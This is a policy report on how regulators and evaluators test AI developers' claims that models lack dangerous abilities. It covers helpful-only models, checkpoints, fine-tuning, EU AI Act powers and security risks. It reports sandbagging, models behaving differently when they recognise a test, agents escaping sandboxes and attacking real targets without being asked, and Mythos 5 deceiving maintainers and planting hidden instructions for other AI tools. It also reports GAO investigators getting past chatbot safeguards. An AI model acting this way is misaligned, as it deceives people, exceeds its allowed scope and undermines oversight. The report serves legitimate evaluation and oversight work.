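| Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attack strategies, some probing by experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes studies with human participants | Several weeks |

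By these estimates, the window of less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was long enough to run automated tests but too short to check and report them in the usual way. It left hardly any time for tailored elicitation. Fine-tuning takes even longer, and the blue team in AISI's own contest misjudged Oak because it had too little time to fine-tune.

AISI tries to save time by writing down its methods, scoring rules and the expected form of its results, and drafting the report, before the model arrives. This also makes it harder to adjust the test afterwards to get a more convenient answer. But some work, such as finding the prompts and tools that suit the model, has to wait until it arrives, and a short testing period reduces the time for this work most.

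AISI moves to a deeper tier when the lighter tests give a concerning or surprising result. This is a weakness when checking inability claims, because a capable model that refuses most of the dangerous tasks, or sandbags on them, may score low enough on the lighter tests for AISI to stop there. AISI acknowledges that lighter tests might miss dangerous abilities, and treats how often this happens as an open question. A helpful-only model is therefore most valuable at the first tier, where AISI compares scores to decide whether to look further.

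When AISI wrote the document, it did not think the science was mature enough for an independent test to certify a system as safe. It also thought it had a long way to go before it could claim to have drawn as much capability out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could. In the terms of a safety case, AISI was saying that it could not yet estimate G reliably.

### The test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case in the table of a government examining a named model with safeguards off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that AISI tested a pre-release version entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers disabled. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model,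 did the same in 6.3% of runs.

These figures combine ability with behaviour. If a model attempts the attack in a share *a* of runs, and succeeds in a share *c* of its attempts, the published rate is

B = a × c

Only *c* measures ability. Since *a* cannot exceed 100%, Astra's ability at this attack, under these conditions, must be at least about 29%, leaving aside sampling error. The test could therefore refute a claim that Astra is incapable of such attacks. (OpenAI makes no such claim, having placed the model at its Critical level.)

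The 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol is much harder to use. If both models succeed in 60% of their attempts, then Astra tried in about 49% of runs and Sol in about 11%, and they differ only in behaviour. But if both tried in half of the runs, Astra succeeded in 58% of its attempts and Sol in 13%, which is a difference in skill. A developer could not cite Sol's low rate as evidence of inability, because Sol may just have stuck to its task more often.

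To separate the two, a tester would count the attempts and also tell each model outright to carry out the attack in the simulation. A helpful-only model would be best for the second test. The unrequested attacks raise a separate concern because they show what the model may do without being told to attack. A control argument or a trustworthiness argument would need to address that concern.

### Washington and AISI's early access

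AISI's access also depends on the American government, because the leading developers are American. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing *Politico*, reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told *Politico* that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

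Within three weeks the administration had reportedly changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on reporting by the *Telegraph*, says developers can again give AISI early access. Neither company had confirmed the request or the reversal when these stories appeared, so both rest on press reports.

The official's description could be consistent with AISI's test of a pre-release Astra, since American testers may have gone first. But a rule about who goes first can still determine how much testing AISI does. If a developer sets aside 30 days before release and the American government uses all of them, AISI has none left. The order also uses resources poorly, because the institute with about eight times the budget has to test second.

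A test after release can still check an inability claim, and a developer can withdraw a closed model if the claim turns out to be wrong. But until then, the public will have been using the model on the basis of that claim. Published weights cannot be withdrawn, so testing before release matters most for models whose weights will be published.

### Fine-tuning closed and open models

Fine-tuning is the least publicly documented kind of access. AISI lists it among the methods it was using in its first year and gives the example of training a model on questions and answers from the subject under test, but it does not name the models. It may have used a private arrangement with a developer, a commercial fine-tuning service or a model with public weights, and each would support a different conclusion about how much access developers are willing to give.

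AISI keeps the tasks it trains models on separate from the tasks it tests them on. A developer who disputes a result from a fine-tuned model would probably question this split first, so a government tester should publish how it divided the tasks.

Governments need no permission to test open-weight models. CAISI has tested several, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone who has the weights can train away refusals, fine-tune the model on dangerous tasks or alter its activations. Testers have no time limit, and the developer can't see their questions or swap in another version of the model during testing. AISI's contest with sandbagging models depended on this freedom, as the teams worked with Llama models.

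Even so, public weights usually do not provide all three kinds of access, because most developers release only the finished weights. AI2, the developer of OLMo 3, is an exception. For most other open models, a government that wants to know when the model began to recognise tests still has to ask the developer for earlier checkpoints.

Governments can run the most thorough tests on open-weight models, which are usually some months behind the best closed ones. For the most capable models, where a wrong inability claim would do the most damage, they depend on the access the developer agrees to give.

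### Testing without the developer's help

In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT without special access, posing as ordinary users. They randomly assigned two of the models to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the developers did not know about the tests.

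All four products at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each product in under 12 hours. After consulting experts, GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable.

This kind of test can disprove a claim of inability but cannot support one. If a public product gives dangerous help, the model behind it can give that help, and no further access is needed to show it. If the product had refused throughout, GAO would have learned only that its safeguards withstood 12 hours of effort by these investigators.

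The positive results also have limits. The investigators combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where details in the plans had come from. The source matters because an inability argument usually concerns how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it. Measuring that would require a comparison group with only internet search. GAO also agreed with Anthropic that the tests involved too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between products, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. With one test per product, a single success is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, at 95% confidence.

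### Would embedded evaluators get more?

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The promises came after both companies' models had broken into real organisations during cyber tests. Embedded evaluators are private bodies with no official powers, but a regulator could rely on their findings, and their access could be deeper than what CAISI or AISI gets.

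Outsiders have usually tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that some of the worst risks may come from models a company uses internally long before release, and that evaluation awareness also limits late tests. These arguments for earlier testing apply to capability tests as well.

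By the end of November, both companies had started. The table shows the arrangements they have disclosed.

| Evaluator | Host | Subject | Disclosed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments | Six staff, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | The first and narrowest of three tiers |
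| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight | Six staff for four months; selected models, including unreleased ones |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | "Agreed access", narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; models, documents and staff that OpenAI approves |
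| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", without much detail |

Checkpoints are the kind of access most clearly on offer. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a passage saying that OpenAI will provide model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data and monitoring systems, depending on what an assessment needs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, reports that Apollo's terms include training checkpoints, tools and computing power. Apollo could use the checkpoints to see whether training makes a model more inclined to deceive its overseers, which is directly relevant to sandbagging.

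It is less clear whether METR's access includes versions without safeguards. Anthropic's risk teams already use helpful-only models, so if METR's access matches theirs, it should be able to use them too. This is an inference from the general terms, and a regulator would want METR to confirm it.

OpenAI's list does not include fine-tuning, though the list is only illustrative and Apollo's computing power might allow some. METR cannot access Anthropic's model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Withholding the architecture need not rule out ordinary fine-tuning, because Anthropic could run the training through an interface that hides the design. But it could make it harder to use custom training objectives or change the model's internals.

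Several researchers say that OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks the assessors are good choices, but agrees that it doesn't meet the pledge. He seems right on both counts, the second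 because someone who can talk only to approved colleagues doesn't have an employee's access.

Conversations with staff may matter less for checking an inability claim than critics suggest, as long as the evaluators have the right versions of the model and enough time. Four months is a large improvement on the six days in total that two METR researchers and one from another non-profit spent on site after the Hugging Face attack. Those researchers had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

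The right to publish matters too. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the deal. A regulator could learn from such a statement which version the evaluators tested and what OpenAI had held back. CAISI has disclosed less than this about most of its 40 evaluations.

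OpenAI's four assessments are mainly about alignment and monitoring, and none is designed to measure whether a model could help make a weapon. SecureBio's review comes closest to checking an inability claim, because Anthropic's risk report covers the company's judgement that its models fall short of CB-2. But SecureBio is in the lowest access tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication rights after the review. To test the CB-2 judgement properly, SecureBio would need not only to read Anthropic's account of the results but also to put its own questions to a helpful-only model, and preferably fine-tune it.

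## What regulators can demand by law

The American and British agreements are voluntary, so a developer can decline to hand over a version that might undermine its inability claim. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the European Commission test a general-purpose AI model itself and fine a developer that does not give it access. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026. The law describes the access in broad terms, so it takes some interpretation to decide whether it covers testing a model without safeguards, at earlier checkpoints and after fine-tuning.

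### When the Commission may test a model

The European Commission's official text of *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office may test a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It may also test a model to investigate risks to the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The second ground covers only models "with systemic risk", which are broadly the most advanced ones, but the office doesn't have to request information first.

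The office could use either ground to check a doubtful inability claim. Suppose a developer reports a low score on a hacking test but won't say how often the model refused. The office could ask for the refusal rate, judge the answer insufficient, and test the model under the first ground. If the scientists had warned about the model's hacking skills, the office could test it under the second ground without asking for the refusal rate first.

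The office must consult the European AI Board, where the member states sit, before it evaluates a model. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, as well as the fines for failing to comply. Before requesting access, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. This would be a good time for the office to ask which versions of the model exist, because the Commission needs to know about a checkpoint to request it.

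The EU's rules for deciding which models carry systemic risk already separate inability from safeguards. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the AI Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can contest this with evidence such as benchmark results, but it cannot argue that safeguards make the model safe. Because the model is compared with the most advanced models of the time, a developer could succeed by showing that its model is less capable than those, even if it is still dangerous. The Commission could still designate such a model as carrying systemic risk on other grounds.

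### What access can include

Article 2 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives an open-ended list of the kinds of access the European Commission can ask for. The regulation took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access may cover the model's interface, source code and weights, and the infrastructure that hosts it. It may also let the Commission inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running, and it may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider".

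On paper, the Commission's legal powers go further than the embedded evaluators' arrangements. The Commission could require Anthropic and OpenAI to provide what they have withheld from those evaluators, as long as it needs the material for its own evaluation.

The Commission's access has to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. The Commission also has to specify the tools, components and conditions it wants, so it can't ask for everything. But it can set minimum technical requirements for speed and capacity, which would help it run enough trials to get a statistically useful result.

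Article 2 forbids "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation", which may be its most useful provision for checking an inability claim. The regulation does not define "materially", but one workable reading is that a constraint is material if it could change the verdict. With a danger threshold of 25%, a constraint that lowered a score from 40% to 12% would be material on almost any reading, while one that lowered it from 3% to 2% might not be.

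The Commission may also require the developer to disable logging of the Commission's tests, as far as needed to protect their integrity and confidentiality. AISI wants a similar guarantee but has to negotiate for it.

Article 2 names neither fine-tuning, nor checkpoints, nor versions without safeguards. The table shows which of its phrases could cover them.

| Access | Best support in the text | Main weakness |
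|---|---|---|
| Finished weights, classifiers off | Access to weights; the ban on material constraints | Refusal training remains |
| Helpful-only model | Employee-level access | The developer may not have one |
| Earlier checkpoints | Access to "all the elements" of the model that the evaluation needs | The developer may argue that a checkpoint is not part of the model, or may have deleted it |
| Fine-tuning | Access to weights; employee-level access | No stated right to train the model, and no rule on who supplies the computing power |

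Classifiers are the easiest case because they are plainly a technical constraint, and they would not affect a copy of the weights that the Commission ran itself. Refusal training is harder because it is part of the weights. A developer could argue that the ban on constraints applies to the access it provides and not to how the model behaves. In that case, the Commission would do better to rely on employee-level access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used helpful-only models in their own tests, so the Commission could ask for the versions their staff use.

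For fine-tuning, the Commission could take the weights and train them on its own hardware, or ask for the training tools that employees use. A filter that removed dangerous examples in the developer's service would also be a constraint. The right to change the system's state may not cover training, because it applies "during interaction with the model", though it could cover changes to the model's activations.

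A developer's best objection is probably that access to a model does not include the right to make a new one from it. The Commission could reply that the EU's own code of practice lists fine-tuning as a normal way to evaluate a model. The developer could also object that a fine-tuned version shows little about a product that users can't fine-tune. That is a reason to interpret the result carefully, but not a good reason to refuse the test.

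### Are checkpoints the same model?

Article 92 gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", so it matters whether an earlier copy counts as the same model. Section 2.2 of the European Commission's guidelines suggests that it does. Under that section, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes everything the developer then does to the model, before or after release. All stages of development count as the same model.

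On this reading, the Commission could request a released model's checkpoints from the end of pretraining and the end of capability training. A helpful-only version that the developer trained from one of these checkpoints would also count as the same model, and so would the early version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested. The small experimental models that developers often train before the main run would probably not count. This could make it harder for the Commission to check how capabilities grow across a family of models, which Goemans and colleagues recommend, unless the other models in the family are also on the market.

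The guidelines explain continuing duties such as documentation and risk assessment, but applying them to access requests requires further interpretation. They are also not legally binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. A developer could therefore argue that the definition never covered a checkpoint used only by its researchers. This argument is weak once the final model is on sale, because the Commission would be evaluating the released model and using the checkpoint as evidence about it.

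Developers have a much stronger argument for refusing access before a model is released. Some lawyers say the Act does not apply to models still in testing, and the Commission partly agrees. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official who said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. That position fits poorly with guidelines that require developers to assess risks continuously from the start of pretraining. In practice, the Commission can probably get old checkpoints of a released model but would struggle to get current checkpoints of an unreleased one.

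According to the FAQ, a model that a company uses internally can still count as being on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that relied on an unreleased model to run a service for European customers might have to give regulators access to it.

Even a clear right to checkpoints is useless if the developer has deleted them, and Article 2 does not require developers to save any. Developers do have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold, which can happen before training ends. The Commission could reply with a list of checkpoints to keep, although it is unclear whether it could require the developer to keep them.

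### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list, so they have to show compliance in other ways.

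The code is much more specific about access than Article 2 is. It provides access for people who test for the developer, whether staff or outsiders, and for independent researchers after release, but it gives the Commission no access to the model. The table summarises the relevant terms from the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| | Lighter tests during development | Full assessment before release | Independent research after release |
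|---|---|---|---|
| Version with the fewest safeguards | Not required | As appropriate | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Not required | Listed as an elicitation method | Not mentioned |
| Checkpoints | Tests at points the developer chooses | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Time | No figure | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | No figure |

Appendix 3.2 governs elicitation in the full assessment. It requires evaluators to use state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation and sandbagging. It lists fine-tuning as an example of such methods, so a developer could leave it out in some cases. But evaluators must also at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers they are worried about. If the developer plans to publish the weights, those attackers will be able to fine-tune the model, so the evaluators will usually have to fine-tune it too.

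Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators get, as appropriate, the model's activations and its gradients, which are the numbers that determine how training changes each weight. They should also get engineering help to find refusals that artificially lower a score. Twenty business days is about four weeks, while AISI had less than one week for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The lighter tests during development are the closest the code comes to checkpoint testing. Developers have to explain when they will run these tests, for example after a certain amount of computing or at the end of a training stage. However, the tests need not meet the standards of Appendix 3, so a developer could put automated questions to checkpoints that refuse to answer most of them. The results help determine whether the developer investigates further, so the lighter tests have the same weakness as AISI's tiers.

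Developers can also skip outside evaluators if they search for qualified ones and fail to appoint any, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. The second exception depends partly on the new model scoring no higher than the old one on quick benchmarks. A new model that refuses more often could pass this comparison while being more capable. Under the code, developers should allow for measurement error in the comparison, and a careful developer would also report both models' refusal rates.

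After release, signatories have to give independent researchers free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. The developer normally cannot delay publication of the researchers' findings for more than 30 business days, which gives them more freedom to publish than SecureBio has under its current arrangement with Anthropic. But the developer sets the criteria for selecting researchers, and the code requires only an "adequate" number of them.

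The developer sends the Commission a report, normally by the day of release. In it, the developer has to compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when it is fully elicited, which is close to the paired reporting that Bowen and colleagues proposed. The developer also has to justify a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, so a developer following the code needs some estimate of the gap G.

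The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a model refuses a share r of the tasks, the chance that none of the five samples contains a refusal is

(1 − r)⁵

At a refusal rate of 70%, the chance that the samples contain no refusals is about 0.2%, so the Commission would almost certainly notice the problem. At a rate of 10%, that chance is about 59%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should whenever a score is close to the danger threshold.

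### Does a developer have to build a helpful-only model?

The code gives evaluators access to a helpful-only version "if it exists". Taken alone, this wording does not require a developer without one to build it. The rest of the code makes that reading harder to defend, because a developer that publishes its weights has to match attackers who can train away the refusals. Such a developer will usually need to train them away too.

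For a closed model, the developer could argue that likely attackers can only prompt the model, so testing it with prompts that get around refusals is enough. But these prompts may work only some of the time, and refusals would then still lower the score. Appendix 3.2 also requires state-of-the-art methods, and leading developers already use helpful-only models. A developer that did not build one would have to explain how it had dealt with refusals equally well.

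Evaluators should also be wary of a version that meets the wording of a legal requirement but not its purpose. A checkpoint from the end of pretraining may have the fewest safeguards, but it follows instructions poorly and may score low for that reason. Comparing it with the released model on harmless tasks would show this.

Under Article 92, the Commission can request access to a helpful-only model but has no stated power to order a developer to create one. It may not need that power, because with the weights it could remove the refusals itself, as Bowen and colleagues did with five Llama models. It could also ask to do this through the developer's own training tools. Either approach would take time and skilled staff.

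### How the Commission has used its powers

By early December 2026, no decision requesting access under Article 92 had become public. Article 2 does not require the Commission to publish such decisions, so some may exist. The only known enforcement so far has been requests for information.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. In some of them, it asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office could conduct its own evaluation.

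On November 6 the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, that requests for information come first and that investigations are possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On December 4, *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), a story by the Cypriot news agency ΚΥΠΕ citing Bloomberg, reported that both companies were expected to face EU investigations. These would concern the incidents, and it is not clear that they would involve testing a model.

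If a developer refused access, the Commission could fine it. The Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. Refusing access to a model that might help people make weapons could arguably meet both conditions. This would give the Commission considerable leverage, but only if it had the staff to test the model once the developer granted access.

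Staffing may be the bigger problem. When the code came out in 2025, the chairs who had led the drafting of its safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and cited AISI, which has no rules to enforce, as a model for recruitment. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio have current arrangements with OpenAI or Anthropic. The rule does not automatically exclude them, but the Commission may find it hardest to appoint some of the evaluators with the most relevant experience.

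### State laws in the United States

American state laws could also impose duties on developers. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their assessments of catastrophic risk. It does not give those evaluators a right to test a helpful-only model or earlier checkpoints, or to fine-tune the model.

An audit under Illinois's SB 315 or New York's RAISE Act would help check an inability claim only if the auditor could run a suitable version of the model or see results from one. An auditor who only has to confirm that a developer followed its own safety policy can work mostly from documents. If that policy allowed tests on a model that refuses, the developer could pass the audit with a score that is weak evidence of what the model can do.

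## Risks of giving testers these versions, and ways to limit them

To check an inability claim properly, a tester needs versions of the model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, which gives developers a real security reason to limit access. But a helpful-only model, a set of checkpoints and a fine-tuned copy carry different risks and need different precautions, so a regulator shouldn't let a developer withhold all of them on general security grounds.

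### What can go wrong with each version

A dishonest tester or a thief could misuse a helpful-only model. Charnock and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who uses one to help with a cyberattack. Outsiders may also gain access through the tester. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key METR used to query public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through part of METR's system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody got sensitive information, but considers both incidents near-misses. If the stolen key had given access to a helpful-only model, the thieves could have used that model until someone cancelled the key.

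Stolen weights are worse than stolen access to a model because nobody can revoke them. Which version the thief took then matters less, because a thief could train the refusals out of a release version.

Checkpoints mainly put trade secrets at risk. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, group training snapshots with training data and information about the training procedure. A rival who compared checkpoints from before and after each training stage might learn which stage made the model good at programming. The risk is smaller if testers can only ask the checkpoints questions and read the answers, which Charnock and colleagues class as black-box access. But an interface that also returns the probabilities of possible next words may reveal the model's size and parts of its design. Withholding those probabilities protects the design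 but makes estimates of capability less precise. Early checkpoints may also lack refusal training, and would then need the same protection as a helpful-only model.

Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous than the release version, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss. The training data are also hazardous because they may contain worked solutions to dangerous tasks. If a government trains a model on secret software vulnerabilities, someone who gets hold of the fine-tuned copy may be able to extract those vulnerabilities. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British government listed secure fine-tuning methods among the tools the institute might develop.

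Testers also need to protect their questions, since a developer that kept them could train its next model on them. Fine-tuning examples reveal even more because they include the answers.

### AISI's runs on the live internet

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks to compare a new hacking exercise with an existing one. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs between July 25 and July 28.

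Most of them belonged to one sustained effort by an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. The agent invented people to vouch for the code, contacted the project's maintainers, and planted hidden instructions for other AI coding tools. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from AISI's technical paper that covers more than 34 hours. A maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

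Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and AISI found none in the 44 runs of the other five models. The choice of model seems to have mattered, but these figures are unreliable as rates because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

AISI identifies several causes. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the permitted scope. But agents also broke the limits in runs where they had what they needed for the intended solution. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloads. It also had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. General security monitoring triggered an alarm when it detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where connections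 come from. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alarm, about three days after the behaviour began.

AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 1, 2026) says that AISI has since tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. AISI could then resume most of its testing. It had also promised to require a specific justification for internet access and to check that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

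### Missing safeguards or an open network?

Willison found it unsurprising that agents attacked real targets when AISI had disabled the classifiers and left the network open. AISI could have closed the network and still measured hacking ability, without the agents' attempts reaching anyone. Keeping the classifiers on might also have stopped the models from attacking the open-source project, but it would probably have blocked much of the hacking exercise too.

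AISI's later tests support closing the network. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with the classifiers off but entirely in simulation, so the model's unrequested attacks reached no real targets. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported another test without safeguards on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in every completed run. AISI could therefore still measure very strong hacking skills under the precautions it adopted after July.

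The July runs are weaker evidence about helpful-only models. AISI had disabled the classifiers, but its account suggests that the models still had their alignment training. The Mythos agent also chose deception as a way to finish its task, without being asked to deceive anyone, so refusal training may not have been the relevant protection.

A test network may be connected to the internet without the tester knowing. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cyber test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations. Irregular, a private company that supplied the test environments, had misconfigured them. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, so they had some reason to assume that everything they could reach was part of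 the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking real systems and continued. Mythos 5 worked out that it was on the live internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Only an unreleased research model stopped of its own accord, and Anthropic thinks even that model went too far.

OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by escaping an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw in the software that fetched packages for it, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Checking the configuration before each run can catch a mistake like Irregular's, but to guard against an unknown flaw, the tester needs a second barrier outside the environment and someone ready to stop the run.

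Testers shouldn't rely on newer models to behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that models newer than Mythos 5 did behave better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognised they were being tested. If they recognised the test, the good behaviour may disappear when a model thinks its actions are real.

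A closed network also doesn't stop people from misusing the model. A dishonest tester in a room with no internet connection could still ask a helpful-only model for help with a weapon and memorise the answer. Preventing that requires carefully selecting and supervising the people who use the model.

### Safer ways to provide access

The table shows the main arrangements and what each one costs the tester.

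| Arrangement | What it protects | What the tester loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning through an interface on the developer's servers | The weights and much of the model's design | Any training method the interface does not offer |
| An isolated or classified facility | The weights, secret tasks and people outside the test | Live websites, some of its usual tools, and easy remote work |
| Accounts that expire | The model, if someone steals or forgets to cancel a login | The chance to repeat the test later |
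| Deletion of fine-tuned copies | The public, from theft or reuse of the most dangerous version | The exact copy behind a disputed result |
| Limits on the developer's logs | The tester's questions and training examples | Some of the developer's help in finding faults |

Bucknall and Trager propose a "research API" that would let trusted researchers fine-tune a model without receiving its weights. They want the API to offer at least supervised fine-tuning, and developers to disclose the details of the training method. A tester checking an inability claim needs those details because fine-tuning that is too weak could fail to reveal an ability the model has.

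This arrangement protects the developer better than the tester, because the tester's examples have to reach the developer's servers. The two sides could instead use a secure enclave, which is hardware designed to keep data private even from the owner of the machine. Charnock and colleagues think such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale. For now, enclaves also require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

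In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called testing at the developer's own site the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to work on site at OpenAI between July 21 and August 11, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The pilot shows that on-site work is possible, although it examined OpenAI's monitoring and not a model's dangerous abilities.

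A government can protect its own secret tasks better in its own facility, and CAISI's agreements already allow testing in classified settings. But the developer then has to trust the government to protect the model.

Testers could give agents in an isolated facility a large stored collection of web pages. OpenAI has replaced live internet access with such a collection in frontier training, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. An agent could look up how a piece of software works but could not open an account or write to a real person. However, the tester would learn little about how well the agent finds fresh information about a target. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, says physically disconnecting whole data centres would be more expensive, because research teams would have to work at sites around the world.

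An account that expires too soon can leave a tester without enough time to finish a test. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a tester with a one-week account could complete only three such runs in sequence. The tester could complete more by running them in parallel if the developer provided enough computing capacity. The expiry date should therefore depend on how long the test takes, and the tester should be able to renew access to repeat it.

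Deleting a fine-tuned copy is usually sensible because few people need it after the test. If the developer later disputes the result, the tester can make a similar copy from the same examples and settings, as long as the developer has kept the original version. However, a tester cannot easily check whether a developer has deleted a copy trained on the tester's secrets, and a developer has the same problem if the tester trained the copy on its own machines.

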